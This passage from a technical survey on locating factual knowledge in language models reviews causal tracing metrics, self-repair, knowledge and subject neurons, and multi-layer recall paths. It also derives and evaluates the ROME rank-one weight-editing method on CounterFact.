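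Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but they advise checking each logit separately. A patch that only damages the model can lower the logit of the wrong answer favoured by the corrupted run. This raises the logit difference, so the patch appears to restore the right answer. They also recommend calculating several measures, since this takes little extra computation once the model has run.

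They object to probability mainly because it exaggerates changes near a threshold. In a test of GPT-2 Medium with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the logit difference rose modestly around layer 17, while the probability jumped. The rank of the correct answer jumped at about layer 15 and did not reflect the other changes. A sharp peak may therefore mark the layer where an answer becomes more likely than the alternatives, even if many earlier layers contributed as much.

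Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the correct answer. If corruption has already reduced that answer's probability to 3 per cent, no component can have an effect below −3 points. Zhang and Nanda missed one of two such heads in the John and Mary task for this reason. In the 2022 traces, the corrupted probability averaged 8.47 per cent, so no state could have an average effect below −8.47 points.

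The measure even affects how special the last subject token appears. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects across all layers of GPT-2 XL at that token and divided the total by the effects at the middle tokens of the subject:

| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise and the logit difference, the middle tokens had a larger total effect than the last token. Swapping subjects flattened the peak across layers but made the last token stand out more on both measures. The totals include the first few layers, where MLP effects in GPT-2 are large for any task, so there could still be a middle-layer peak at the last token. But the totals suggest that using probability in 2022 made recall look more concentrated at the last token than the logit difference would have.

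### Restoring a state or corrupting it

Causal tracing puts clean states into a corrupted run, which tests for sufficiency. Many experiments do the reverse, which tests for necessity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), for example, defines activation patching as replacing activations in a normal run and measuring the loss. Two papers that report activation patching may therefore have tested different claims.

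Heimersheim and Nanda explain the consequences with a circuit in which parts A and B feed into part C, and only C directly affects the output. C needs both A and B to be intact in an AND circuit, but only one of them in an OR circuit.

| Circuit | Restore only A in a corrupted run | Corrupt only A in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | No recovery, because B is still corrupted | The behaviour fails |
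| C = A OR B | The behaviour returns | No loss, because B is still clean |

B gives the same results as A, and C has an effect in every case. In the AND circuit, restoring parts one at a time therefore finds only C, while corrupting them one at a time finds all three. In the OR circuit, these results are swapped.

Factual recall could easily contain both kinds of circuit, because the model has to combine a subject with a relation and may carry the same information about the subject along several routes. Causal tracing can miss parts that work only in combination. Restoring clean attention outputs at the last subject token had only a small effect, so those outputs were not enough to restore the answer, but the model may still need them. The later freezing test on GPT-J is better evidence of whether it does.

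Causal tracing also reveals little about how the model processes the relation. The noise doesn't alter words such as "is in downtown", so components that process only those words receive clean input in all three runs, and restoring their clean activations changes nothing.

### Self-repair

Corrupting a part can also give a misleading result because later layers may compensate for the damage. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts from CounterFact.

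"The Hydra Effect" measured the importance of each attention and MLP layer in two ways. The first multiplied the layer's output by the vocabulary matrix to get its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer. The second replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the final logit fell. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the direct contribution. It should have fallen by at least as much, since replacing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers.

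The later layers had changed their behaviour. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more. Late MLP layers often lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lowered it less after the replacement. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

If self-repair makes up for 70% of a removed layer's effect, removing a layer that contributes 5 to the correct answer's logit would lower the final logit by only 1.5. A layer that contributes 2 and has no backup would look more important. Complete self-repair would hide the first layer's contribution. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an output y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u and the backup f is zero. If an experimenter sets x to zero, f becomes u and y does not change, even though x supplied the whole output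 in the intact model.

A part with a complete backup is not strictly necessary, but it may produce all of the behavior when the model runs without intervention. Finding that removing a part has no effect is therefore only weak evidence that the part is unimportant. Backups also leave open whether the responsible part is the one that normally produces the behavior or the one that can take over.

Chinchilla was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot have caused its self-repair. The experiment intervened at the last token of the prompt, so its figure of 70 per cent may not apply to the last subject token. However, *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) reports backup routes at the subject in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

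### Checks for a localisation experiment

The simplest check of the software is to run it without patching anything. The output should stay exactly the same, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) confirms that it does in its own experiments.

Control patches show how much recovery an arbitrary change can produce. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026), patching the early third of Qwen2.5-14B's layers recovered 73.1 per cent of failed examples, compared with 42.3 per cent for the late third and 20.5 per cent for a random-patch control. The paper acknowledges that the control's recovery rate makes the effect sizes harder to interpret. It also treats a model's results as exploratory if the model scores below 80 per cent on a check called identity recovery, as three of the first five models did.

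Researchers should also report whether their patches push the model into unnatural states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that this happens often, across many methods, and that it can activate pathways the model does not normally use. Swapping subjects does not fully solve the problem, because a run that combines states from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum is unnatural even if both prompts are ordinary. According to research reviewed in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), patching estimates include interaction effects that grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations.

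*reward-lens* automatically measures how far a patched activation lies from the component's usual activations, accounting for their spread and correlations, and flags distances above 2. It treats a flagged patch as suspect if its effect is at least 10 per cent of the original difference in output.

Averages should be reported with some indication of how much results vary between prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that importance scores in GPT-2 Small differ from input to input even with exact patching. Meng and colleagues (2022) reported 95 per cent confidence intervals, which show how precisely they estimated the mean but not how many facts follow the average pattern.

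Researchers who study large models often use attribution patching, which estimates the effects of many patches from gradients instead of running each one. The estimate is a linear approximation, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) discusses how it can fail when the network responds non-linearly. Researchers should therefore confirm their most important results with exact patches.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a demanding standard for the whole experiment: restoring the proposed parts should bring the behaviour back, removing them should destroy it, replacing them with something simpler should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to examples not used in the search. The 2022 traces included neither a removal test in an otherwise clean run nor a separate set of facts to confirm the peak.

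## Whether a fact sits in single neurons, in one layer or along several routes

Causal tracing locates facts only coarsely. Restoring ten adjacent MLP modules in GPT-2 XL restores 64,000 neurons together, so it cannot show whether a fact depends on four of them or on most of them. It also cannot show whether the model has only one way of recalling that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Researchers have since looked for facts in individual neurons, in the flow of information between tokens, and in the sequence of layers that must process a fact's subject.

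### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) make the most local claim, arguing that a few neurons express each fact. They studied BERT, a transformer that fills in a blank using the words on both sides. Their version has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored every neuron at the blank by how much it contributes to the probability of "Dublin".

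The score uses integrated gradients, the method that gave Meng and colleagues scattered heatmaps when they applied it to GPT-2 XL. If w̄ is the neuron's normal activation and P(αw̄) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has only a fraction α of that activation, the score is

Attr(w) = w̄ · ∫ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα, with α running from 0 to 1

In practice, they replaced the integral with a sum over 20 steps. They used many steps because the slope at the normal activation can mislead. Suppose the probability of "Dublin" climbs from 30 to 42 per cent as the activation goes from 0 to 2, then stays flat up to the normal activation of 4. The slope at 4 is zero, which would suggest that the neuron does nothing. Multiplying the slope at each step by the step size and adding up the results gives 0.12, the total rise in probability.

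Silencing the neuron would also lower the probability by the same 0.12. In general, the exact integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The score as defined therefore measures the effect of silencing one neuron while the rest of the model runs as usual, so it tests whether that neuron is necessary.

A neuron might score highly because it helps with grammar, even if it has nothing to do with Ireland. To remove such neurons, Dai and colleagues used several phrasings of each fact, about nine on average, assuming that the phrasings shared only the fact itself. For each phrasing, they kept the neurons that scored at least 20 per cent of the highest score. From these, they selected the neurons that appeared in more than 70 per cent of the phrasings, adjusting this threshold in steps of 5 percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and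 five.

The procedure found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, most of them in the top layers. It always returns about that many, even for a fact that depends on 400 neurons, so the number is not evidence that facts are highly local in the network, although people sometimes cite it that way.

Setting the chosen neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. These are relative changes, so a probability of 50 per cent would fall to about 35. When Dai and colleagues instead chose neurons by how active they were, setting them to zero lowered the probability by only 1.5 per cent.

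The suppression result is weaker evidence than it looks because the score already measures the effect of silencing a neuron, so the experiment partly repeats the test used to select the neurons. Texts that played no part in the selection provide better evidence. Dai and colleagues collected web pages that mention both the subject and the object of a fact, masked the object and measured the activation of the fact's neurons. It averaged 0.485, compared with 0.019 for texts that mention only the subject and −0.018 for random texts.

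It is less clear what the neurons respond to, but a good part of each small set seems to be tied to the relation, such as being a capital, rather than to the particular fact. The neurons for Dublin were very active on a sentence that calls it Ireland's "capital and largest city" (5.77), and much less active on one that calls it an iconic destination (1.27). A neuron that detects the word "capital" would behave the same way. Pairs of facts with the same relation also shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different relations.

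### Word patterns or knowledge

To see what else the same method would find, Niu and colleagues applied it to the English grammar rule that words like "this" or "those" must agree with the noun that follows. BERT had to fill the blank in sentences such as "Carl cures ___ horses".

The search found one neuron for singular words and one for plural words. It picked out the plural neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and for none paired with "this" or "that". Suppressing that neuron made plural words less likely, including words such as "two" and "several" that were not used in the search, and made most singular words more likely. By Dai and colleagues' measures, grammatical number was about as localized as a typical fact, and its neurons were in the same top layers.

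However, the plural neuron did not follow the grammatical rule exactly. Suppressing it also made "scattered" less likely, although that word appears more often with plurals but can also go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that such neurons reflect which words tend to occur together, and that MLP modules hold "token expression patterns" that do not amount to knowledge.

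They also found that suppressing the chosen neurons changed the model's choice between the right and the wrong word in at most 5.2 per cent of cases, even though the probabilities shifted noticeably. They think these neurons hold a lot of information but the rest of the model determines which word it picks.

The experiment shows that finding a few influential neurons is not evidence that a model stores facts in a special way, because the method finds them for grammar too. Whether word patterns rule out knowledge depends on what one requires of knowledge. A model that learns only from text may well hold the link between Ireland and Dublin as a statistical regularity, and that regularity could still have a location. The low rate of changed answers is a bigger problem for the original claim, because if four neurons stored a fact, silencing them should usually remove it.

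One possible explanation is that other neurons also store the same fact. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes distinct sets of neurons that hold the same fact, so the model needs only one set to be active. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) likewise reports subsets that can each express a fact independently. The filter across phrasings is also a problem because it keeps only neurons that most phrasings share, so it would discard any neuron that matters for only one phrasing. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) reports that many facts do not fit the assumption of a fixed set of neurons, and that neurons are better associated with queries than with facts.

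Balogh (2026) makes a harsher criticism in *Darkness Visible*, which repeated the scoring in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2. Eight neurons were among the 20 highest-scoring for at least 16 of 20 different prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each prompt's top 20 store a particular fact. Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points. Balogh argues that these neurons push the model towards common words like "the", and that the facts reach this layer through attention.

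Twenty prompts and one layer are weak evidence for that conclusion, and the last layer may be a special case, since Balogh found no comparable group of neurons in the other eleven layers. The result also doesn't necessarily apply to BERT, as Balogh acknowledges. It is still a useful warning about the method, because neurons can strongly influence an answer without storing it.

### Neurons for subjects

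A more recent claim about single neurons is easier to defend, partly because it requires less of them. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond to a person or place whichever fact about it the prompt concerns. Their main model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and they tested 200 well-known subjects.

They gave the model phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron at the last token of the name. They expressed each activation as a number of standard deviations above or below the neuron's average on ordinary prompts, and ranked the neurons by

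S = (mean activation)² / (standard deviation across the phrases)

This score favours neurons that are strongly and consistently active. A neuron with a mean activation of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 18, while one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 6 scores 6. For 99 per cent of the subjects, the highest-ranking neuron was in the first six of 28 layers.

To test whether recall depends on the neuron, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by a negative number. With a factor of −3, a score for recalling facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump barely changed. The neurons of 131 of the 200 subjects passed a test of this kind. However, a negative factor reverses the neuron's contribution to the residual stream instead of just removing it, so removal alone might impair recall much less.

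To test whether activating a single neuron is enough to recall a fact, they replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave X the average hidden state of many subjects. They then activated the one neuron for the missing name, such as Obama. They used 109 questions for which the model ranks the right answer among its top five tokens when the name is present. Activating the right neuron brought the answer back into the top five in 63.3 per cent of cases. Activating another subject's neuron did so in 1.8 per cent, no better than the average state alone.

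The same result may not hold with weaker activation or in other models. Yona and colleagues chose the activation strength separately for each subject, from a range of up to 200 times the neuron's typical deviation from its mean. In the six other models they tested, the causal evidence was weaker and less consistent.

The neurons also may not always stand for a subject. Misspellings of Obama's name mostly led to one neuron, and the name of Paris in several languages mostly led to another, which suggests that these neurons represent something more abstract than a string of letters. But in the published list, the city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, and so do Troy and Helen of Troy. Since the search looks only at the last token of a name, it may sometimes have found a neuron for the last word.

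### Three stages of recall

A neuron that identifies Obama does not by itself explain how the model recalls his wife's name. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) divided the recall process into stages. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model completes correctly. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple".

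Their method, attention knockout, stops one token from attending to another. They set the score for a chosen pair of tokens to minus infinity in every head of a layer, before the softmax turns the scores into attention weights. That pair's weight becomes zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to 1. If the last token gave weights of 0.6 to the subject, 0.3 to the relation and 0.1 to itself, blocking the subject would raise the other two to 0.75 and 0.25.

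Unlike causal tracing, attention knockout damages a normal run, so it tests whether the blocked attention is necessary. Information can still get around a block by passing between the same two tokens in an earlier layer, or through a third token. To reduce this, Geva and colleagues blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. These windows make the location less precise, as they do in causal tracing.

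Blocking the last token's access to the subject reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking its access to the other words reduced the probability by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive the relation before the subject, and this order held whichever came first in the sentence.

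To see how the representation of the subject changes across layers, Geva and colleagues multiplied the hidden state at the last subject token by the vocabulary matrix and looked at the 50 highest-ranking tokens. For "Iron Man", at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these tokens include "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". To measure how many of the tokens were related to the subject, they collected words from Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject and counted how many of the 50 tokens were among them. The share rose through the layers to nearly half.

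Cancelling the outputs of early MLP modules at this token, ten layers at a time, cut that share by about 88 per cent. Cancelling attention outputs cut it by less than 30 per cent. The early MLP modules therefore do most of the work of enriching the subject with related information, at least in GPT-2 XL. (In Qwen-based models, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) attributes more of the recall at this token to early attention.)

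An enriched state contains tokens related to the subject, but many of them are wrong answers to any given question. The tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok" and "Thailand". A count of words from Wikipedia measures only how closely the tokens relate to the subject.

To find where the answer emerges, Geva and colleagues looked at what each attention module adds to the last token. In 68.2 per cent of the prompts, at least one attention module's output had the model's final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLP modules. The answer's average rank in the subject's own state was about 1,000, so attention does much more than copy the most prominent word from it.

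The resulting account has three stages. MLP modules in the lower layers enrich the subject's state, the relation reaches the last token, and attention in the upper layers then uses the relation to extract the answer from the subject. As in the 2022 hypothesis, the last subject token is important, but attention has a more active role.

Attention heads may also store some of the facts. In 30.2 per cent of the cases in which attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, one of the heads had weights that link the subject directly to the answer. Multiplying those weights by the vocabulary matrix on both sides placed the answer among the ten tokens that the head associates most strongly with a token of the subject's name. These links were spread over 150 heads. The calculation only approximates what the head does, because it uses the plain embedding of the name, whereas the head receives an enriched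 state. Still, the result makes it hard to maintain that MLP modules alone hold the facts.

### Several routes through the layers

The enrichment stage covers many layers, and the 2023 experiments do not show which of them are needed to recall a particular fact. Hochman and colleagues tried to find out for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For each model they used 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it completes correctly with a single token. Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which should be completed with "German".

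They first test when the model has finished processing the name. An operation called "lock" copies the state of "Angela Merkel" after a given layer into all later layers, so they cannot change it. If the model still answers "German", it did not need to process the name any further. The earliest layer at which this works averaged 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, but was as late as 15 or 20 for some prompts.

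The next step is to find which of the layers up to that point are needed. This uses a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which the model completes with "English". An operation called "isolate" sends Merkel's name through only a few chosen layers, passing the output of each one straight to the next. The layers in between receive the states for Bill Gates's name. If the model still answers "German", the skipped layers are not necessary for that answer.

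A search then makes the largest jump it can at each step. In the Merkel example, lock gives layer 9 as the upper limit. If the embedding of her name is sent directly into layer 5, the model wrongly answers "English". Sending it into layer 4 works, and from there the search can jump to layer 8. Hochman and colleagues call the layers it finds a minimal attribute-computation path. The path is minimal in the sense that removing any layer breaks it, but a shorter path through other layers may exist.

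The average path length, counting the embedding as a step, was 5.91 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen. The name therefore passes through about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen, so no single layer retrieves a typical fact. The paper also describes the paths as non-contiguous, which fits Qwen much better than Llama. In Qwen, 78.6 per cent of the paths skip at least one layer, compared with only 33.1 per cent in Llama. The average Llama path skips 0.7 layers, and two-thirds of Llama's paths are unbroken runs of layers from the bottom.

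#### Alternative paths

Hochman and colleagues then repeated the search without the upper limit, which let the path end anywhere in the model. They found a different path for 80.1 per cent of prompts in Llama and 82.7 per cent in Qwen. The alternative paths were longer, at 9.47 steps in Llama and 10.47 in Qwen, and ended much higher, around layers 14 and 18 respectively. For about a third of the prompts, they could also join the beginning of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer.

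A path that counts as different may still share layers with the original. The alternative paths skip an average of 6.46 layers in Llama and 10.4 in Qwen, so most of them probably differ considerably from the original.

The table shows the results of four more tests. The percentages are failure rates, the share of prompts the model no longer answered correctly. "Finished state" means the state of the name at the end of the path.

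| What the experimenter does | Llama, main path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, main path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the finished state, and all later ones, with those of the other subject | 99.5% | 95.0% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Supplies the finished state only to the layers above the path | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.1% | 76.9% |
| Supplies it to the layers on the path and above | 34.5% | 48.3% | 53.2% | 64.6% |
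| Supplies it to every layer | 37.0% | 62.0% | 62.7% | 78.7% |

The high failure rates in the first row mean that the model relies on the name's state after the path has ended. The second row shows that this state is often not enough. In Llama, supplying it to the layers above a main path gave the right answer for 55.5 per cent of the prompts. For the rest, the model seems to need the earlier states as well. But some of these failures may occur because the lower layers in this test contain the states of Bill Gates. Later tokens can read those states, so the model may receive a conflicting signal even when it has the information about Merkel.

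Later tokens receive information from the name before the path is complete. For half of the main paths in Llama and 63.8 per cent of those in Qwen, at least one layer on the path has to pass information about the subject to a later token. In about 15 per cent of all paths, layer 0 already has to do this, though the model is very unlikely to have determined by then that Merkel's language is German.

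#### What the paths leave open

The search greedily takes the largest jump available and never goes back to try a smaller one, so it can miss other paths. Hochman and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a lower limit on the number of routes. The path found also depends on the comparison subject. Bill Gates, like Merkel, is a person with a mother tongue, so the search can leave out a layer that does the same thing for both, even if recall depends on it.

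They also checked whether the other subject's conflicting states had distorted the paths, by giving each skipped layer the most recent state from the path instead. The lengths hardly changed, but the alternative paths ended about four layers later in Llama and three layers later in Qwen. The number of steps a fact needs is therefore a more reliable finding than the layers where an alternative path takes those steps.

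A larger uncertainty is whether the model uses the alternative routes in normal operation. The experiment forces the model to answer while most of its layers are processing the wrong person. In that case, later layers can do what earlier ones usually do, much as they compensate for damage in the experiments on self-repair. Hochman and colleagues say they do not know whether an undisturbed model uses these later layers to enrich the subject or whether the layers are remnants of training. The result shows that the model has spare capacity to recall the fact, but not that it normally recalls the fact along several routes at once.

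### Which findings fit together

Some of the disagreement about location comes from where each group looked. Dai and colleagues placed facts in the top layers and Meng and colleagues in the middle ones, which Niu and colleagues treat as a contradiction. But the search for knowledge neurons covered only the position of the blank, where BERT produces its answer, so it could not have found anything at the subject. Knowledge neurons may act late in recall, in which case they are compatible with an earlier stage that enriches the representation at the subject.

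Neurons for subjects are also compatible with paths through several layers. When Yona and colleagues activated the neuron for Obama in layer 2, all the layers above could still process the result, so the neuron may start the recall of many facts without containing any of them. Hochman and colleagues found some evidence against a separate step that identifies the subject. They tried to decode the subject's full name from the states along each path, and succeeded for only 12.9 per cent of the main paths in Llama and 9.1 per cent in Qwen. However, a failure to decode the name is weak evidence that the model has not identified the subject, and the two studies used different models.

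The three-stage account still holds if we take its order to describe only where the largest effects lie on average. The knockout results don't rule out some information leaving the subject early. The paths in Llama and Qwen suggest that this happens for many facts, so enrichment and transfer overlap.

The claim that a handful of neurons store a fact is very likely wrong, because silencing them has only a modest effect and other neurons and layers can supply the same fact. The chosen neurons may still influence the answer. The evidence from attention heads conflicts with the view that only MLP modules store facts. It is compatible with the freezing test, since a head can contribute to an answer and still depend on MLP modules to process the subject first.

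The depth of recall is harder to judge. In GPT-2 XL, the freezing test put the transition at about layer 18 of 48. Llama usually doesn't need to process the subject after layer 5 of 32. The two models may work differently, but the tests also use different standards, since lock checks only whether "German" remains the top answer, while causal tracing measures its probability. Middle layers that make the model more confident without changing its answer would affect the causal tracing result but not the lock result. Running lock on GPT-2 XL and recording the probability would separate the two explanations.

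## How ROME rewrites a fact in one layer's weights

Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test, by editing a model's weights, their hypothesis that middle MLP modules recall facts at the last subject token. If they are right, changing one matrix in one of those modules should be enough to make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, however the question is worded, without changing where it places other landmarks.

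### From a subject to a new answer

ROME edits W, the second weight matrix of an MLP module. The columns of W are the neurons' value vectors. ROME treats all the neurons' activations at one token as a single key k and the module's output as a single value v, so W stores an association if Wk = v. (In Geva and colleagues' use of the term, each neuron has its own key.) In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 numbers and a value has 1,600.

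ROME starts an edit by computing k*, the key for the subject. The experimenter runs the model on text ending in "Space Needle" and records the activations at the last subject token in the chosen layer. Because these activations depend slightly on the preceding words, ROME puts short random texts before the name and averages the results. The paper gives the number of random texts as 50 in one place and 20 in another, but the exact number hardly matters, since using 60 produced the same overall score as the standard setting, 89.2. Using none lowered the score to 86.1.

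The next step is to find a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". The weights stay fixed for now. The experimenter replaces the module's output at the last subject token with a trial vector z, then adjusts z by gradient descent, for at most 20 steps, to reduce the loss

L(z) = average of −ln P("Paris" | random text + prompt) + λ · KL divergence after "Space Needle is a"

The first term becomes smaller as "Paris" becomes more likely. For a single prompt, raising its probability from 0.1 per cent to 90 per cent reduces the term from 6.9 to 0.1. The KL term, with weight λ, penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". Without it, the search might settle on a vector that makes the model describe the Space Needle as a Parisian café. Meng and colleagues call this kind of side effect essence drift, and the KL term doesn't always prevent it. After an edit that named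 Microsoft as the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

The search for v* can end with any vector that leads the layers above to produce the word "Paris", regardless of how the model represents Paris elsewhere.

Finally, ROME changes W so that it maps k* to v*. Of the many matrices that would do this, ROME uses the one that disturbs the existing associations least.

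### Deriving the update

Let the columns of K be the keys already stored in the matrix, and the columns of V their values. The derivation assumes that training has made W the best least-squares fit, meaning that W minimises the sum of squared errors ‖WK − V‖². It follows that

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The new matrix Ŵ should also keep this error as small as possible, but it has to satisfy Ŵk* = v* exactly. Constrained problems of this kind have a standard solution, which introduces a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers and looks for the point where the derivative of

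½‖ŴK − V‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk* − v*)

with respect to Ŵ is zero. This gives

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λ(k*)ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from this one removes V. With C as shorthand for KKᵀ, what remains is

(Ŵ − W)C = Λ(k*)ᵀ

C is symmetric, so multiplying by its inverse gives the update rule:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

To find Λ, apply both sides to k* and require the result to be v*. Since (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* is a single number, we can divide by it:

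Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator is the difference between the desired output and the current one. The update is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. Every neuron's value vector shifts by a multiple of Λ that depends on the neuron. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk.

Nobody knows the true K and V, but the formula needs only C. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys, recorded at tokens of every kind, not just subject names, while the model processed Wikipedia articles. An average over a sample is enough because any constant factor in C cancels out of the formula. The assumption about W is an idealisation, since training reduces errors in predicted words and never compares W's outputs with a list of stored values.

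Suppose a module has two neurons and two outputs, and W is the identity matrix, so it returns every key unchanged. The module stores four keys equal to (1, 0) and one equal to (0, 1), so C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. The new association maps k* = (1, 1) to v* = (3, 1).

- C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1)
- (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25
- Λ = ((3, 1) − (1, 1)) / 1.25 = (1.6, 0)
- Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ has the rows (0.4, 1.6) and (0, 0)

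The new matrix has the rows (1.4, 1.6) and (0, 1), and it maps (1, 1) to (3, 1) as required. The frequent key (1, 0) now produces (1.4, 0), an error of 0.4, while the rare key (0, 1) produces (1.6, 1), an error of 1.6. Over the five stored keys, the squared errors total 4 × 0.4² + 1.6² = 3.2. An update that ignored frequency would shift both outputs by 1, giving a total squared error of 5. C therefore shifts the error towards inputs that rarely occur in ordinary text.

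### CounterFact and its three scores

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on zsRE, an existing set of questions and answers, where the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time. They did not consider this a demanding test. The facts in zsRE are true, so a model may already assign them a high probability, and the questions that check for side effects concern randomly chosen facts that an edit is unlikely to affect. On those questions, every editing method scored between 23.2 and 24.9 per cent, close to the unedited model's 24.2.

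They therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It contains the prompt used for the edit, two paraphrases, and ten neighbourhood prompts about other organisations in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent. An edit is most likely to spill over onto neighbours like these, because their keys probably resemble the university's. Three scores summarise the result:

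- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new object ("Glasgow") is more probable than the old one ("Ankara") on the edited prompt.
- The paraphrase score is the same share for the paraphrases.
- The neighbourhood score is the share of neighbourhood prompts on which the old object is still more probable than the new one.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, which stays low if any of them is low. For example, fine-tuning GPT-J gave scores of 100.0, 96.6 and 10.3, which have an ordinary average of 69 but a harmonic mean of 25.5.

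All three scores compare the probabilities of only two words. If the model gives "Glasgow" a probability of 2 per cent and "Ankara" 1 per cent, the edit counts as a success, even if the model would write something else. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) adapted the format to moral judgements. One of its edits changes what confessing to a mistake demonstrates from "accountability" to "self-incrimination".

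The table shows the results for 7,500 records on GPT-2 XL.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

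ROME's neighbourhood score was only 2.7 points below the unedited model's 78.1. With plain fine-tuning, the new fact carried over to paraphrases, but the model's answers about many of the neighbours also changed. Limiting the size of the weight changes protected the neighbours, but then the new fact often failed to appear in paraphrases.

Editing knowledge neurons with the method of Dai and colleagues achieved very little. This fits the finding by Niu and colleagues that suppressing such neurons rarely changes a model's answer. However, the comparison is not quite a fair test of the original method, because Dai and colleagues developed it for BERT and the comparison used another group's version for GPT-2.

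ROME's lead is too large for the choice of score to explain. The edit is weaker on new wordings than you would expect from its paraphrase score of 96.4. The new object's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt and 62.7 points on paraphrases.

Some of the generated texts are better evidence of a changed fact than the scores. After an edit that put Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond. The edit didn't mention the loch, so the model must have connected the new location with information it already had.

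### Editing every layer and token

If the early site found by causal tracing is where the model recalls facts, edits should work best there. Meng and colleagues tested this by applying ROME at each combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL, taking the key from that layer and token.

Edits worked best at the last subject token, where the scores for paraphrases and for neighbours both peaked in the middle layers. Edits at earlier or later tokens either failed to carry over to other wordings or also changed unrelated subjects. Edits generalised best at layer 18, next to layer 17, where the traces peaked for MLP modules.

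Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation because tracing, which restores activations, and ROME, which rewrites weights, had both identified the same place, and nothing in ROME's formula favours the last subject token or the middle layers. They concluded that they understood both where the model stores facts and how. The sweep shows that this is a good place for ROME to edit, but it doesn't settle whether the model stores facts there.

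"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also tested an edit at the late site, fine-tuning the attention weights of layer 33 with a limit on the size of the changes. In the paper's example, the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Both this model and the ROME model put the tower in Rome when given the original prompt. When the prompt was "What is the Eiffel Tower?", the model with edited attention called it a symbol of France, and the ROME model called it the symbol of Rome. This is the main support for the idea that the early site involves knowing a fact and the late site only saying a word. However, the comparison changes both the site and the editing method. The method may explain part of the difference, because fine-tuning with limited weight changes also generalised poorly on an MLP module in the CounterFact results.

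### What the edit leaves unchanged

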